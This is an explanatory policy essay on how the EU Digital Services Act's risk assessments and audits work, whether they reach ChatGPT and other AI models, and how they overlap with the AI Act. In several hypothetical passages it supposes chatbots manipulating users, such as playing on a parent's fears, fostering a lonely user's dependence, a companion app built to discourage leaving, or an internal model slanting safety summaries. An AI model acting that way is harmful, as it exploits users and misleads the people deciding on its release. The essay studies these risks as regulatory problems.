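# The EU's Platform Audit Rules as a Template for Overseeing Manipulation Risks from AI Models

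## The Digital Services Act and why its audits interest AI regulators

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the harm their systems could do to society, act on what they find, pay an outside organisation to audit them every year and give researchers access to data. Legislators designed these duties for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, but they now also apply to a chatbot. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act.

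### Feeds, chatbots and manipulation

A social media feed influences people by choosing. Software known as a recommender system picks, out of everything that users have posted, what each person sees and in what order. It writes nothing itself. It puts a post near the top for some people and leaves it out for others, and a change to the ranking can alter what millions of people read the same day. Recital 70 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) acknowledges that such systems help people find information, and also that they amplify certain messages and stimulate behaviour online. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's binding articles.)

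A chatbot influences people by writing each message for a single reader, using whatever that reader has just disclosed. If a parent asks whether to vaccinate a child and objects to the answer, the chatbot can reply to that particular objection, and then to the next. A second parent with the same question may get a differently worded reply. An outsider can study a feed by recording what it shows to many accounts, but studying a chatbot's influence means studying private conversations.

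Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is narrower in one respect, because it works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. The chatbot persuades the parent if it changes their mind with accurate figures on side effects, but it manipulates them if it invents the figures or plays on a fear they mentioned earlier. Questionnaires before and after the conversation could record the same change of opinion in both cases, so identifying manipulation also requires examining how the change came about. Manipulation doesn't require an argument either. A website can manipulate users by hiding the cancel button three menus deep.

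The DSA does not define manipulation, but it bans "dark patterns", and recital 67 comes close to a definition. Dark patterns are practices that distort or impair people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". *The Digital Services Act*, the European Commission's overview for the public, gives aggressive pop-ups and misleading consent buttons as examples. The words "or in effect" would be useful to anyone auditing a chatbot, because the auditor would not have to settle whether software can intend anything. Recital 67 also covers fairly mild practices, such as giving one option more visual prominence than another when asking for a decision. Ordinary lawful advertising does not count as a dark pattern in itself. Recital 69 adds a concern about advertisements that match people's interests closely enough to appeal to their vulnerabilities.

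It is less clear whether these rules fit a conversation with a chatbot. The ban concerns the "structure, design or functionalities" of an online interface, and a chatbot's sentence is not obviously any of those. The ban also binds online platforms, which are a separate legal category from search engines. When Article 34, on risk assessment, mentions manipulation, it refers to people manipulating the service, for instance with fake accounts and bots. A chatbot that manipulates its own user would have to fall under other risks the article lists, such as those to consumer protection or mental well-being.

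### The law and its enforcers

Before the DSA, the EU relied on the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. According to HIIG's *Cards on the table* (2026), an introduction to the DSA from a Berlin internet research institute, the DSA keeps the Directive's central principle that platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. It adds duties about how companies run their services, and some of these duties apply even when no post breaks the law. In recital 84, the European Parliament and Council told the largest services to also look at legal information that contributes to systemic risks, including misleading content. This is relevant to AI manipulation because most persuasion, and a good deal of manipulation, is legal speech.

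The Act entered into force on 16 November 2022, and the Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023, according to the chronology on europeansources.info, an index of EU documents. Designation puts a service under the Act's strictest rules, which take effect four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Act has applied to other services since 17 February 2024, according to Transition Pathways' *Digital Services Act*, an EU information page. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 currently designated services in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, and the newest three have until January 2027 to comply.

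The Commission alone enforces the Digital Services Act's special duties for designated services, which include the risk assessment and the audit. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that supervises smaller services based in its country and decides which researchers may receive non-public data from designated services. The Coordinators form the European Board for Digital Services, which the Commission chairs without a vote and in which each member state has one vote. The Board is mainly advisory, and its tasks include helping the authorities analyse audit reports.

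HIIG worries that this arrangement fragments responsibility while leaving the most important leverage with the Commission, which is under geopolitical pressure. For audits, the concern about the Commission seems stronger, since no other regulator has comparable power over them. Fragmentation is a more plausible problem for researchers, whose applications end up with the Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base.

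### From designation to enforcement

An imaginary video app with 60 million monthly users in the EU can show how the parts connect.

1. The Commission designates the app because its average monthly users, counted over six months, exceed 45 million, roughly a tenth of the EU's population.
2. The company assesses the risks to society from the app's design, functioning and use. Suppose its staff find that teenagers who linger on one extreme-diet video soon see little else. The company must repeat the exercise at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.
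3. The company then has to mitigate what it found, with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It might alter the ranking so that diet videos no longer follow one another.
4. An independent organisation audits the company, at the company's expense and at least once a year. The auditor is entitled to all relevant data and premises, and to answers to its questions. It gives an opinion on whether the company has complied with its duties: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Here the auditor finds that nobody tested whether the new ranking reduced teenagers' exposure. It gives a negative opinion on that duty and recommends a test, with a deadline.
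5. The company replies within a month in an "audit implementation report". It can accept the recommendation, or refuse it, in which case it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.
6. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company publishes it, together with its reply, the results of the risk assessment and the mitigation measures. It may cut confidential passages from the public versions, but the Commission and the national Coordinator receive everything.
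7. A university team doubts that the new ranking achieved much. It applies to the Coordinator, which can approve its members as "vetted researchers" for that project and require the company to give them the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or how well the company's measures against them work.
8. The Commission can investigate at any point. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a law professor's running summary, sets out the usual course: requests for information, an opened investigation, a preliminary finding and a final decision, which can bring a fine. The company can avoid that outcome by offering binding commitments to change.

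The steps also inform one another. Auditors may use the work of vetted researchers, and the documents from step 2 become evidence if the Commission investigates. The Board publishes a yearly report on the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them.

Both mitigation and the audit depend heavily on the company's own first assessment of its risks. If the staff in step 2 never look at diet videos, the company has no finding to act on in step 3, and the auditor has to notice the omission. The company also has discretion in step 3. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds no indication in the law that a company must mitigate every risk it identifies; the company chooses, under the Commission's supervision. Articles 34 and 35 set no numerical limit on exposure. To decide whether a measure is "effective", an auditor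 therefore needs audit criteria, meaning standards for judging whether the company has met its duty, from outside those two articles.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also makes some companies assess and reduce "systemic risks". The DSA uses the same phrase, but the two laws have different tests for what counts as a systemic risk.

Under the DSA, a systemic risk is a risk to society that arises from the design, functioning or use of a designated service. The Act does not formally define the term, but Article 34 lists categories ranging from illegal content to harm to elections and health. Palumbo reads the list as open-ended, so other risks could be added case by case. A risk is systemic mostly because of the size of the audience. HIIG notes that it is unsettled whether the service has to cause the harm or merely make it worse.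 This distinction could decide a case about a chatbot that encourages a belief its user already held.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk starts with what a model can do. Under *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on the model.

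Palumbo thinks the AI Act and the DSA differ little in practice on systemic risk. On this reading, harm to "society as a whole" is so broad that the AI Act's list is in effect as open as the DSA's. Palumbo adds that the AI Act's reference to the EU market may mean little, because both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market and courts should read both in that light. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) instead calls the market wording a problematic limitation, since the risks extend to social relations and political processes. Peers reports that the case law has not yet discussed how the DSA overlaps with other EU law.

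Palumbo's argument is convincing about which interests the two laws protect, but it does less to reconcile them on who must protect those interests. Palumbo accepts that an AI developer can create systemic risk with few customers, a marked difference from the DSA. Manipulation is more troubling in the reverse case, where a product has many users but its model is no longer among the most advanced. A companion app with 50 million users might run on a two-year-old model and still have as strong a hold over lonely people as ever. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes this as the "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its systemic-risk status because newer models have overtaken it, even though neither the risk nor the way people use it has changed. The DSA would cover the app only if it counted as a platform or a search engine.

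### Models and products

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different kinds of task, and developers can build it into many products. It typically learns from very large amounts of data. Under *Recital 97*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a product with models inside it. A company may offer the same model to other firms through a programming interface or as a download, and those firms may modify it. A model that treats users fairly in one product could behave quite differently in another, where a firm has instructed it to keep customers talking or to close a sale. An audit of the first product would miss the model's behavior in the second, and a test of the model alone could miss its behavior in both.

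Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model inside a service designated under the DSA falls under the DSA's risk management system. The developer is then presumed to have met the matching AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. The quality of a DSA risk assessment could therefore determine how much separate scrutiny the model gets.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act differ most over who does the checking. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), but *Recital 114* (also in the European Commission's edition) allows that testing to be internal or external. By contrast, a service designated under the Digital Services Act must hire an outside auditor every year, publish the result and give vetted researchers data they can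 use to contest it. Anyone who doubts that a company should be the main judge of whether its own model manipulates people has reason to study how these requirements have worked.

However, the precedent comes from feeds and search engines, where an auditor can compare what a ranking system showed to a set of accounts before and after a change. A pass is harder to define for AI models, because every conversation is different and the user may have asked for a persuasive argument. It remains unclear which parts of the DSA's regime could work for models, and what evidence would show this.

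## Which services and models the rules cover

Whether a company has to examine an AI product for manipulation depends largely on how many users the service has in the EU, under the Digital Services Act, and how much computation was used to train the model, under the AI Act. A product can meet one threshold, both, or neither.

### Counting users

Search engines must count their own average monthly "active recipients" in the EU and publish the figure at least every six months, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Online platforms have the same duty. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had all declared that they reached the threshold of 45 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. A lower figure would not necessarily have prevented their designation, since Article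 33 lets the Commission use any other information it has. The first risk assessment is due within four months of notification.

A service can exceed the 45 million user threshold by a small margin. Slaughter and May puts Roblox at 46.6 million users, 1.6 million above it. A designated service that stays below the threshold for a whole year loses its designation.

### Challenges in court

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed how the Commission counted its users. It sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers use its site through a "Partner Programme". The Commission counted all of the site's more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the value of the Programme's sales.

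In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, sided with the Commission (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23*, 2025). Zalando counted as an online platform only because of its Partner Programme, the one part of its service where outside sellers supplied the information. But Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen that information. When Zalando and a partner sold the same dress, they shared one product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as exposed. A chatbot company that claims only a third of its users ever search the web would likewise need records to prove it.

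Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that its rules for designated services violated fundamental rights, including the company's freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfere with this freedom, because they can be expensive and technically complex, but found the interference justified. In *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the court also held that a threshold based on user numbers is not arbitrary, since a platform of that size can expose many people to illegal content.

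Amazon also argued that online marketplaces cannot create systemic risk because, unlike banks, they don't depend on one another, so the failure of one doesn't bring down the next. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, explains that the court disagreed because the DSA is about risks to society as a whole, which a single service can create if it reaches enough people. This argument matters more for AI, because an AI company might likewise say that its users' conversations are private and unconnected, so no harm spreads from one to another. After the Amazon judgment, that defence looks weak for any service above the threshold.

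Both rulings are under appeal. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Amazon has also appealed. The Commission won the Amazon case but has appealed too, arguing that the judges should not have let Amazon contest the law's validity in the way it did, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission prevails, later challengers may find it harder to attack the threshold. Peers adds that the General Court rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026. OpenAI was not among the challengers Peers listed on 18 October, though it still had time to sue.

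### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI's published figures count only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* records 11.2 million monthly EU users in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just short of the threshold. On 22 October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Search Engine Journal gives 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. The latest count, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

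Those numbers alone were not enough to decide the matter, because the threshold applies only to online platforms and search engines. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and "returns results in any format" in which they can find information related to their request.

ChatGPT fits the part about searching quite well. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall exploring the idea in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. OpenAI has since built search fully into the product. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the Commission, and OpenAI in its own transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to deny the label now. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers*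 (2026) argues that the words "any format" cover a written answer as well as a list of links.

The word "intermediary" is harder to apply to chatbots. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points out that intermediaries are supposed to be neutral towards other people's content, whereas a chatbot seems to produce most of its output itself. Barata, a critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, wanted to separate tools that only help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even if the answers are based on a search.

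Verfassungsblog replies that ChatGPT is a hosting service, one of the DSA's types of intermediary, because it stores users' feedback to personalise its results. This is the weakest part of its case. In the Zalando judgment, the court held that the retailer's own shop was not a hosting service because the information there came from Zalando itself. Answers that ChatGPT composes similarly seem to come from OpenAI. The intermediary label better suits the links and retrieved passages in an answer, which come from other people's websites.

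The Commission was slow to decide whether the DSA covers ChatGPT. In October 2025 a spokesman told reporters that language models might fall under the DSA on a "case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online. In late April 2026 the Commission was still assessing the question, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). It designated ChatGPT on 31 August, explaining briefly that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The decision was still unpublished on 3 September, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), in which the media law researcher Tobias Mast considers the classification reasonable but expects some provisions to fit imperfectly.

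Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives a reason for not calling ChatGPT a platform. That label would imply that the model's output is someone else's material, and could shield OpenAI from liability for it. This is only a partial explanation, because the DSA also classes search engines as intermediaries.

The label also depends on where a developer puts its chatbot. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

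OpenAI's special duties start in January 2027, more than fourteen months after its first user figure above the threshold. By September 2026, ChatGPT search had gained another 65 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot can go through several new models during a gap that long, and nobody has to assess them under the DSA's special rules.

### Conversations without a search

ChatGPT does not search the web for every reply, so the DSA may not cover all of its replies. Stan, citing reporting by Politico, gives the example of an election: the DSA should now cover a request to name the local candidates, but may not cover a conversation about which of them to vote for. That conversation offers far more room for manipulation than a list of names. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers had asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether separating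 them would leave gaps.

Article 34 may offer a way to include plain chat. It requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. The product's design supports them, since search and chat share a window and one conversation can move between them. If ChatGPT looks up the candidates and the user then asks which one to trust, the reply may rely on the pages already retrieved, without a new search. A risk assessment that covered the first reply but not the second would be artificial.

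Precedent may favour a narrower reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not for its messaging. In the Zalando judgment, the court also divided a hybrid business by function, although it counted everyone who visited. On that approach, "related systems" might mean only the systems that support search, such as those that select and rank sources. Before the Commission designated ChatGPT, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between Search and Platform* that it is a hybrid of search engine and platform, and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both. The Commission also calls ChatGPT a hybrid, but designated it only as a search engine.

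A narrow reading would still let regulators examine the model to some extent. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that a model's design and training data affect the information it presents to searchers. A model that tends to flatter people could also do so in its search answers. But an assessment confined to search would be much more likely to miss influence that builds up over weeks of personal conversation, such as when a lonely user comes to depend on the chatbot's approval.

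Advertising could slightly widen the assessment. OpenAI recently began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, according to Slaughter and May. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the assessment. If an advertisement appears beside an ordinary chat, OpenAI would have to consider how the two interact.

### The AI Act's computation threshold

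Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic.

Engineers often estimate the total for a standard model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. The calculation does not include the number of people who will use the model.

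A threshold based on training computation has an advantage over counting users. A developer can estimate the computation before training ends, and Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The duties can therefore apply from a model's first day on the market. But computation is only a rough indicator of general capability, and an even rougher one of manipulation. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can behave very differently if one developer has trained its model to keep users talking.

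The threshold is also only a presumption. A developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, do include audience, such as the number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. So a widely used model below the threshold could come under the rules, but only if the Commission designates it. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes.

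### A model inside a designated service

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations runs inside a designated service, its developer is presumed to have met the Act's matching duties because the service is subject to the DSA's risk rules. The recital does not cover cases where an auditor finds the company's risk assessment poor.

The exception for risks outside the DSA applies only if those risks "emerge and are identified" in the model. Help with building a chemical weapon could plausibly qualify, because it has little to do with a search engine's usual effects on society. Manipulation is less likely to qualify, because the DSA already lists harm to elections, consumer protection and mental well-being. A company could therefore argue that its DSA assessment covers manipulation and that the AI Act requires nothing more.

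The recital's wording limits that argument somewhat. The presumption applies "to the extent that" a model is embedded in a designated service, which suggests that it should not cover other companies' use of the same model elsewhere. If plain chat falls outside the DSA's risk rules, the presumption should not cover it either. In addition, a recital can guide how a law's binding articles are interpreted but cannot override them, and no article of the AI Act repeats this presumption.

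Recital 118 is harder to apply when two companies are involved. Suppose a designated search engine licenses its model from an outside developer. The search company assesses the risks of its own service, but the AI Act's duties belong to the developer, which may never see that assessment. It is not obvious why the search company's assessment should fulfill the developer's duties.

### Four cases

Suppose that the same model, trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, runs in four different settings.

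| Setting | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | Special duties apply from January 2027 | Model duties apply, but the law presumes the matching ones met |
| Companion app with 300,000 EU users | No designation | Duties fall on the model's developer |
| Downloaded copy on a private computer | No service to designate | Duties fall on the developer that released it |
| Model used only inside its developer | No public users to count | Duties mostly do not apply |

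A parent asks ChatGPT about a vaccine's side effects, and it searches the web. Under the DSA, OpenAI has to consider whether such answers could harm public health, and an auditor checks its assessment. The parent then talks about their fears for an hour without triggering another search. OpenAI might say that the DSA doesn't cover that hour, and that it has met its AI Act duties because ChatGPT is a designated service. Each position is arguable, but if regulators accepted both, nobody would have to assess the conversation.

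A small company might build a companion app on another developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the app send messages to the model and receive replies. The company might give the model a name, a personality and a memory of each user, and instruct it to discourage people from leaving. The developer has to assess the model but may know little about these instructions. The AI Act's ban on seriously harmful manipulative techniques applies to the app, but no outside auditor has to check whether the app uses such techniques.

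*Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) places standalone chatbots, including the companion service Character.AI, in a "regulatory grey zone" under the DSA. An app that neither searches the web nor publishes users' posts is hard to classify as a search engine or a platform, however many users it has. The DSA also counts each service's users separately. If 200 companion apps with 300,000 different users each relied on the same model, the model would reach 60 million people, but no app would come near the DSA's user threshold.

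Releasing a model for anyone to download does not exempt the developer from the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, but the developer can no longer monitor how people use the copies or withdraw them. A political campaign could retrain a copy to write messages that exploit voters' anxieties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, the campaign would normally take on a model provider's duties only if its changes used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and this kind of retraining needs far less.

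The DSA may become relevant again if the campaign posts its messages on a large social network, which must assess risks to elections. If the campaign emails them, no designated service is involved. The systemic-risk duties would usually not apply in the first place to a downloadable model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

A developer might keep its strongest model for its own staff. Under Recital 97, the AI Act's model duties do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Only a few hundred employees may use such a model, but some of them make decisions that affect millions of people. For example, if the model summarises safety tests for managers deciding whether to release a new chatbot, a slanted summary could change their decision.

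The exemption becomes harder to claim the more a public product depends on the model. A model that grades the replies used to train the next public chatbot is arguably essential to that product, so the developer would struggle to call its use purely internal.

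## How platforms assess and reduce their own systemic risks

Much of the oversight under the Digital Services Act depends on companies assessing their own risks. The first companies covered by the rules have now done so four times, and outside reviewers have studied the results in some detail.

### What Article 34 covers

In the Council of the EU's copy of the adopted Act, Article 34 names four categories of risk that every assessment must include:

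- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

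For every risk category except illegal content, the Act refers to "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a company can't wait until somebody has been harmed before assessing a risk. It also has to consider how severe and how probable each risk is.

Article 34 also requires the company to examine how its own systems influence the risks: its recommender systems and other algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and how it enforces them, its advertising and its use of data. Suppose a false rumour spreads that polling stations in one region have closed early. The company should consider whether its ranking favours posts that attract angry replies, whether its moderators read the local language, and whether its rules cover the rumour. It should also consider whether somebody could pay to promote the rumour, and whether advertisers could use its data on users to target particular voters with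 it. The company must also look for deliberate manipulation of the service, for example by networks of fake accounts, and for differences between regions and languages.

A company that studied only the rumour would learn about its users but not about its own decisions. The list of causes is meant to make it study those decisions too, and most criticism of the published assessments concerns how they handle this task.

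Besides the yearly assessment, the company must do an extra one before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so the company first decides for itself whether a feature qualifies. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in its second yearly report on systemic risks, notes that companies must publish these extra assessments too. Automatic playback on a video app might qualify, and a chatbot's memory of months of earlier conversations seems an obvious candidate. A new version of the underlying model is harder to classify, because it could change every reply without adding anything users would recognise as a feature.

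### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 lists eleven kinds of mitigation. A company can redesign its service, rewrite its terms, improve its moderation, test and adapt its algorithms, restrict advertising, or strengthen its internal testing and supervision. It can cooperate with other companies and with "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators have approved to report illegal content. It can also give users better information, protect children through measures such as age checks, and label deepfakes. None of these measures is compulsory in itself, since the Act provides only that mitigation "may include" them.

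The measures a company chooses must fit the specific risk and take particular account of fundamental rights. The Act does not give a separate test for each word in "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Roughly, a measure is effective if it reduces the risk, and proportionate if the reduction justifies the limits on users' rights and the burden on the company. Deleting every post about an election would stop false rumours about polling stations, but it would restrict free expression far too much to be proportionate. The Board warns that the election category is not a "catch-all" for unpleasant debate, and that measures affecting lawful political speech need special care. Making a chatbot refuse every political question would raise the same difficulty, because it would stop the chatbot from informing voters as well as from manipulating them.

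Pornhub and its auditor disagree about whether checking every visitor's age would be proportionate. In its 2026 assessment, the company again refused to do so, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Its auditor rejected the argument. Much depends on how many visitors would go elsewhere, which evidence could help to establish.

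### Scoring a risk before and after controls

Most large social media companies score each risk twice. The "inherent" risk is the severity and probability before any safeguards, which companies call controls. The "residual" risk is what remains once the controls are in place.

In its 2024 report on Facebook, for example, Meta divided the Act's list into seven systemic risks and added an eighth, "deceptive and misleading" (Bernard, 2024, *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*). Under these it set out 19 problem areas and 122 individual risks. The added category covers users who deceive or defraud other users, usually for personal gain, although its name sounds close to manipulation. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a HIIG study (Watolla, 2026), records the tiers Facebook gave to three kinds of illegal content, with a higher tier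 meaning a higher risk.

| Risk on Facebook | Tier before controls | Tier after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 2 | 2 |

Meta rates the risk of hate speech by combining its likelihood with its severity, which depends on how widely the harm spreads, what kind of harm it is and who suffers it. This puts the risk at tier 4, or tier 2 once Meta takes its controls into account.

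Watolla notes that Facebook's report gives the combined tier without the separate values for probability and severity, so readers can't tell whether hate speech started at tier 4 because it was common or because it was severe. The report also doesn't show how much each control lowered the score. The tiers are only ranks, so the drop from 4 to 2 doesn't mean that Meta halved the amount of hate speech. Intellectual property infringement stayed in tier 2, either because the controls achieve little there or because the scale is too coarse to show their effect.

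The reports also supply little data for checking such scores. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society organisation in The Hague, examines Facebook's 2025 report. Facebook listed ways in which harm from moderation errors "can manifest", such as removing permitted posts or missing prohibited ones, but did not report to what extent these errors had occurred during the year.

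Comparing companies is even harder. According to Watolla, in their 2024 reports Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. The companies also judge severity by different criteria. X considers whether a harm can be remedied, while TikTok considers which groups it affects. X and Facebook number their tiers of residual risk in opposite directions. Tier 1 is the most serious on X, so "Tier 2" means a medium risk on X but a fairly low one on Facebook.

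TikTok's work on election risk shows that a risk score can be incomplete. Its method rates severity by the number of people affected in the EU, the type of harm, the groups involved and whether the harm reaches society as a whole, and it rates probability by likelihood and past volume. TikTok's assessment devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In late 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after reports of influence operations and claims that TikTok had amplified one candidate, Călin Georgescu. The Commission then opened an investigation that covers TikTok's recommender systems.

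According to Bernard (2025) in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, TikTok's 2025 report described its measures during the Romanian elections at length, very likely in self-defence. Two networks of advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, reviewed the report in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). They found a clearer description of the recommender and an admission that content can spread rapidly, but no empirical study and no negative finding. A more useful assessment might have shown how often TikTok recommended videos about each candidate each week, and what share of those videos came from accounts it later removed.

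### Reviews of the published reports

Outsiders see the assessments late because companies may wait for the audit before they publish. The first set became public only in November 2024, more than a year after the earliest assessments. Some companies released their 2023 report then, and others released their 2024 one. The Commission had meanwhile refused access to one assessment on a general presumption that such documents are confidential, and the European Ombudsman found this to be maladministration. Publication has since sped up in some cases. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) appeared in December 2025, earlier than the Act required.

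Liberties and EPD compared the election sections of the reports published in late 2024 and late 2025. Their first review, Reich and Calabrese (2025), *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, covered Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X, and the second added LinkedIn. The second review rated each company on four benchmarks taken from Articles 34 and 35:

- whether the report examines the company's own design as a cause of harm;
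- whether it looks beyond disinformation at election time, for instance at the exclusion of minority voices;
- whether an outsider could check that the mitigation works;
- whether it is open about the staff responsible and the influence of outside groups.

The scale had five points: very weak, weak, limited, strong and very strong.

| Company | Design as a cause | Breadth | Checkable mitigation | Openness |
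|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company was rated "strong" on any criterion, and Liberties and EPD found no substantive change between the two sets of reports. Companies mostly attributed election risks to "bad actors", such as foreign influence campaigns, and described their ranking systems as neutral tools that others might abuse. The reports listed many safeguards but included no baseline figures, measured outcomes or comparisons with alternative measures.

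The ratings deserve some caution. The review lists questions for each benchmark but gives no rule for telling "weak" from "limited", so two readers might well grade the same cell differently. The reviewers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and regulators may have received more. Still, anyone can check that baseline figures are missing without relying on the grades. The grades also apply to the reports, not the services. X scores as well as Google partly because its report is clearly organised, which is no evidence that X is safer for elections.

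ECNL examined how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube assessed their effects on fundamental rights in three rounds of reports from 2023 to 2025. It found that the companies did not explain how they had assessed individual risks, treated fundamental rights less carefully than other risks, and gave little relevant data. It also found that they did not show how consultation had affected the results and neglected the EU's different languages and regions. The later reports were better organised and easier to read, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

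TikTok rated its residual risk for fundamental rights "Medium" in 2025, but ECNL could not find out which rights the rating covered or how TikTok had reached it. On privacy, YouTube discussed other parties' access to people's data but said little about its own profiling and targeted advertising. That omission would be serious in an assessment of manipulation, because knowing a person's habits and worries makes that person easier to exploit.

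The figures that do appear can mislead. X reported that users had appealed about 2% of the labels it uses to restrict a post's reach, and that 1% of those appeals had succeeded. At those rates, 100,000 labelled posts would lead to 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. X concluded that the labels were roughly 99% accurate. That calculation leaves out the 98,000 posts whose authors never appealed, some of whom may not have noticed the label or may have thought an appeal pointless. It also relies on X's own decisions about the appeals.

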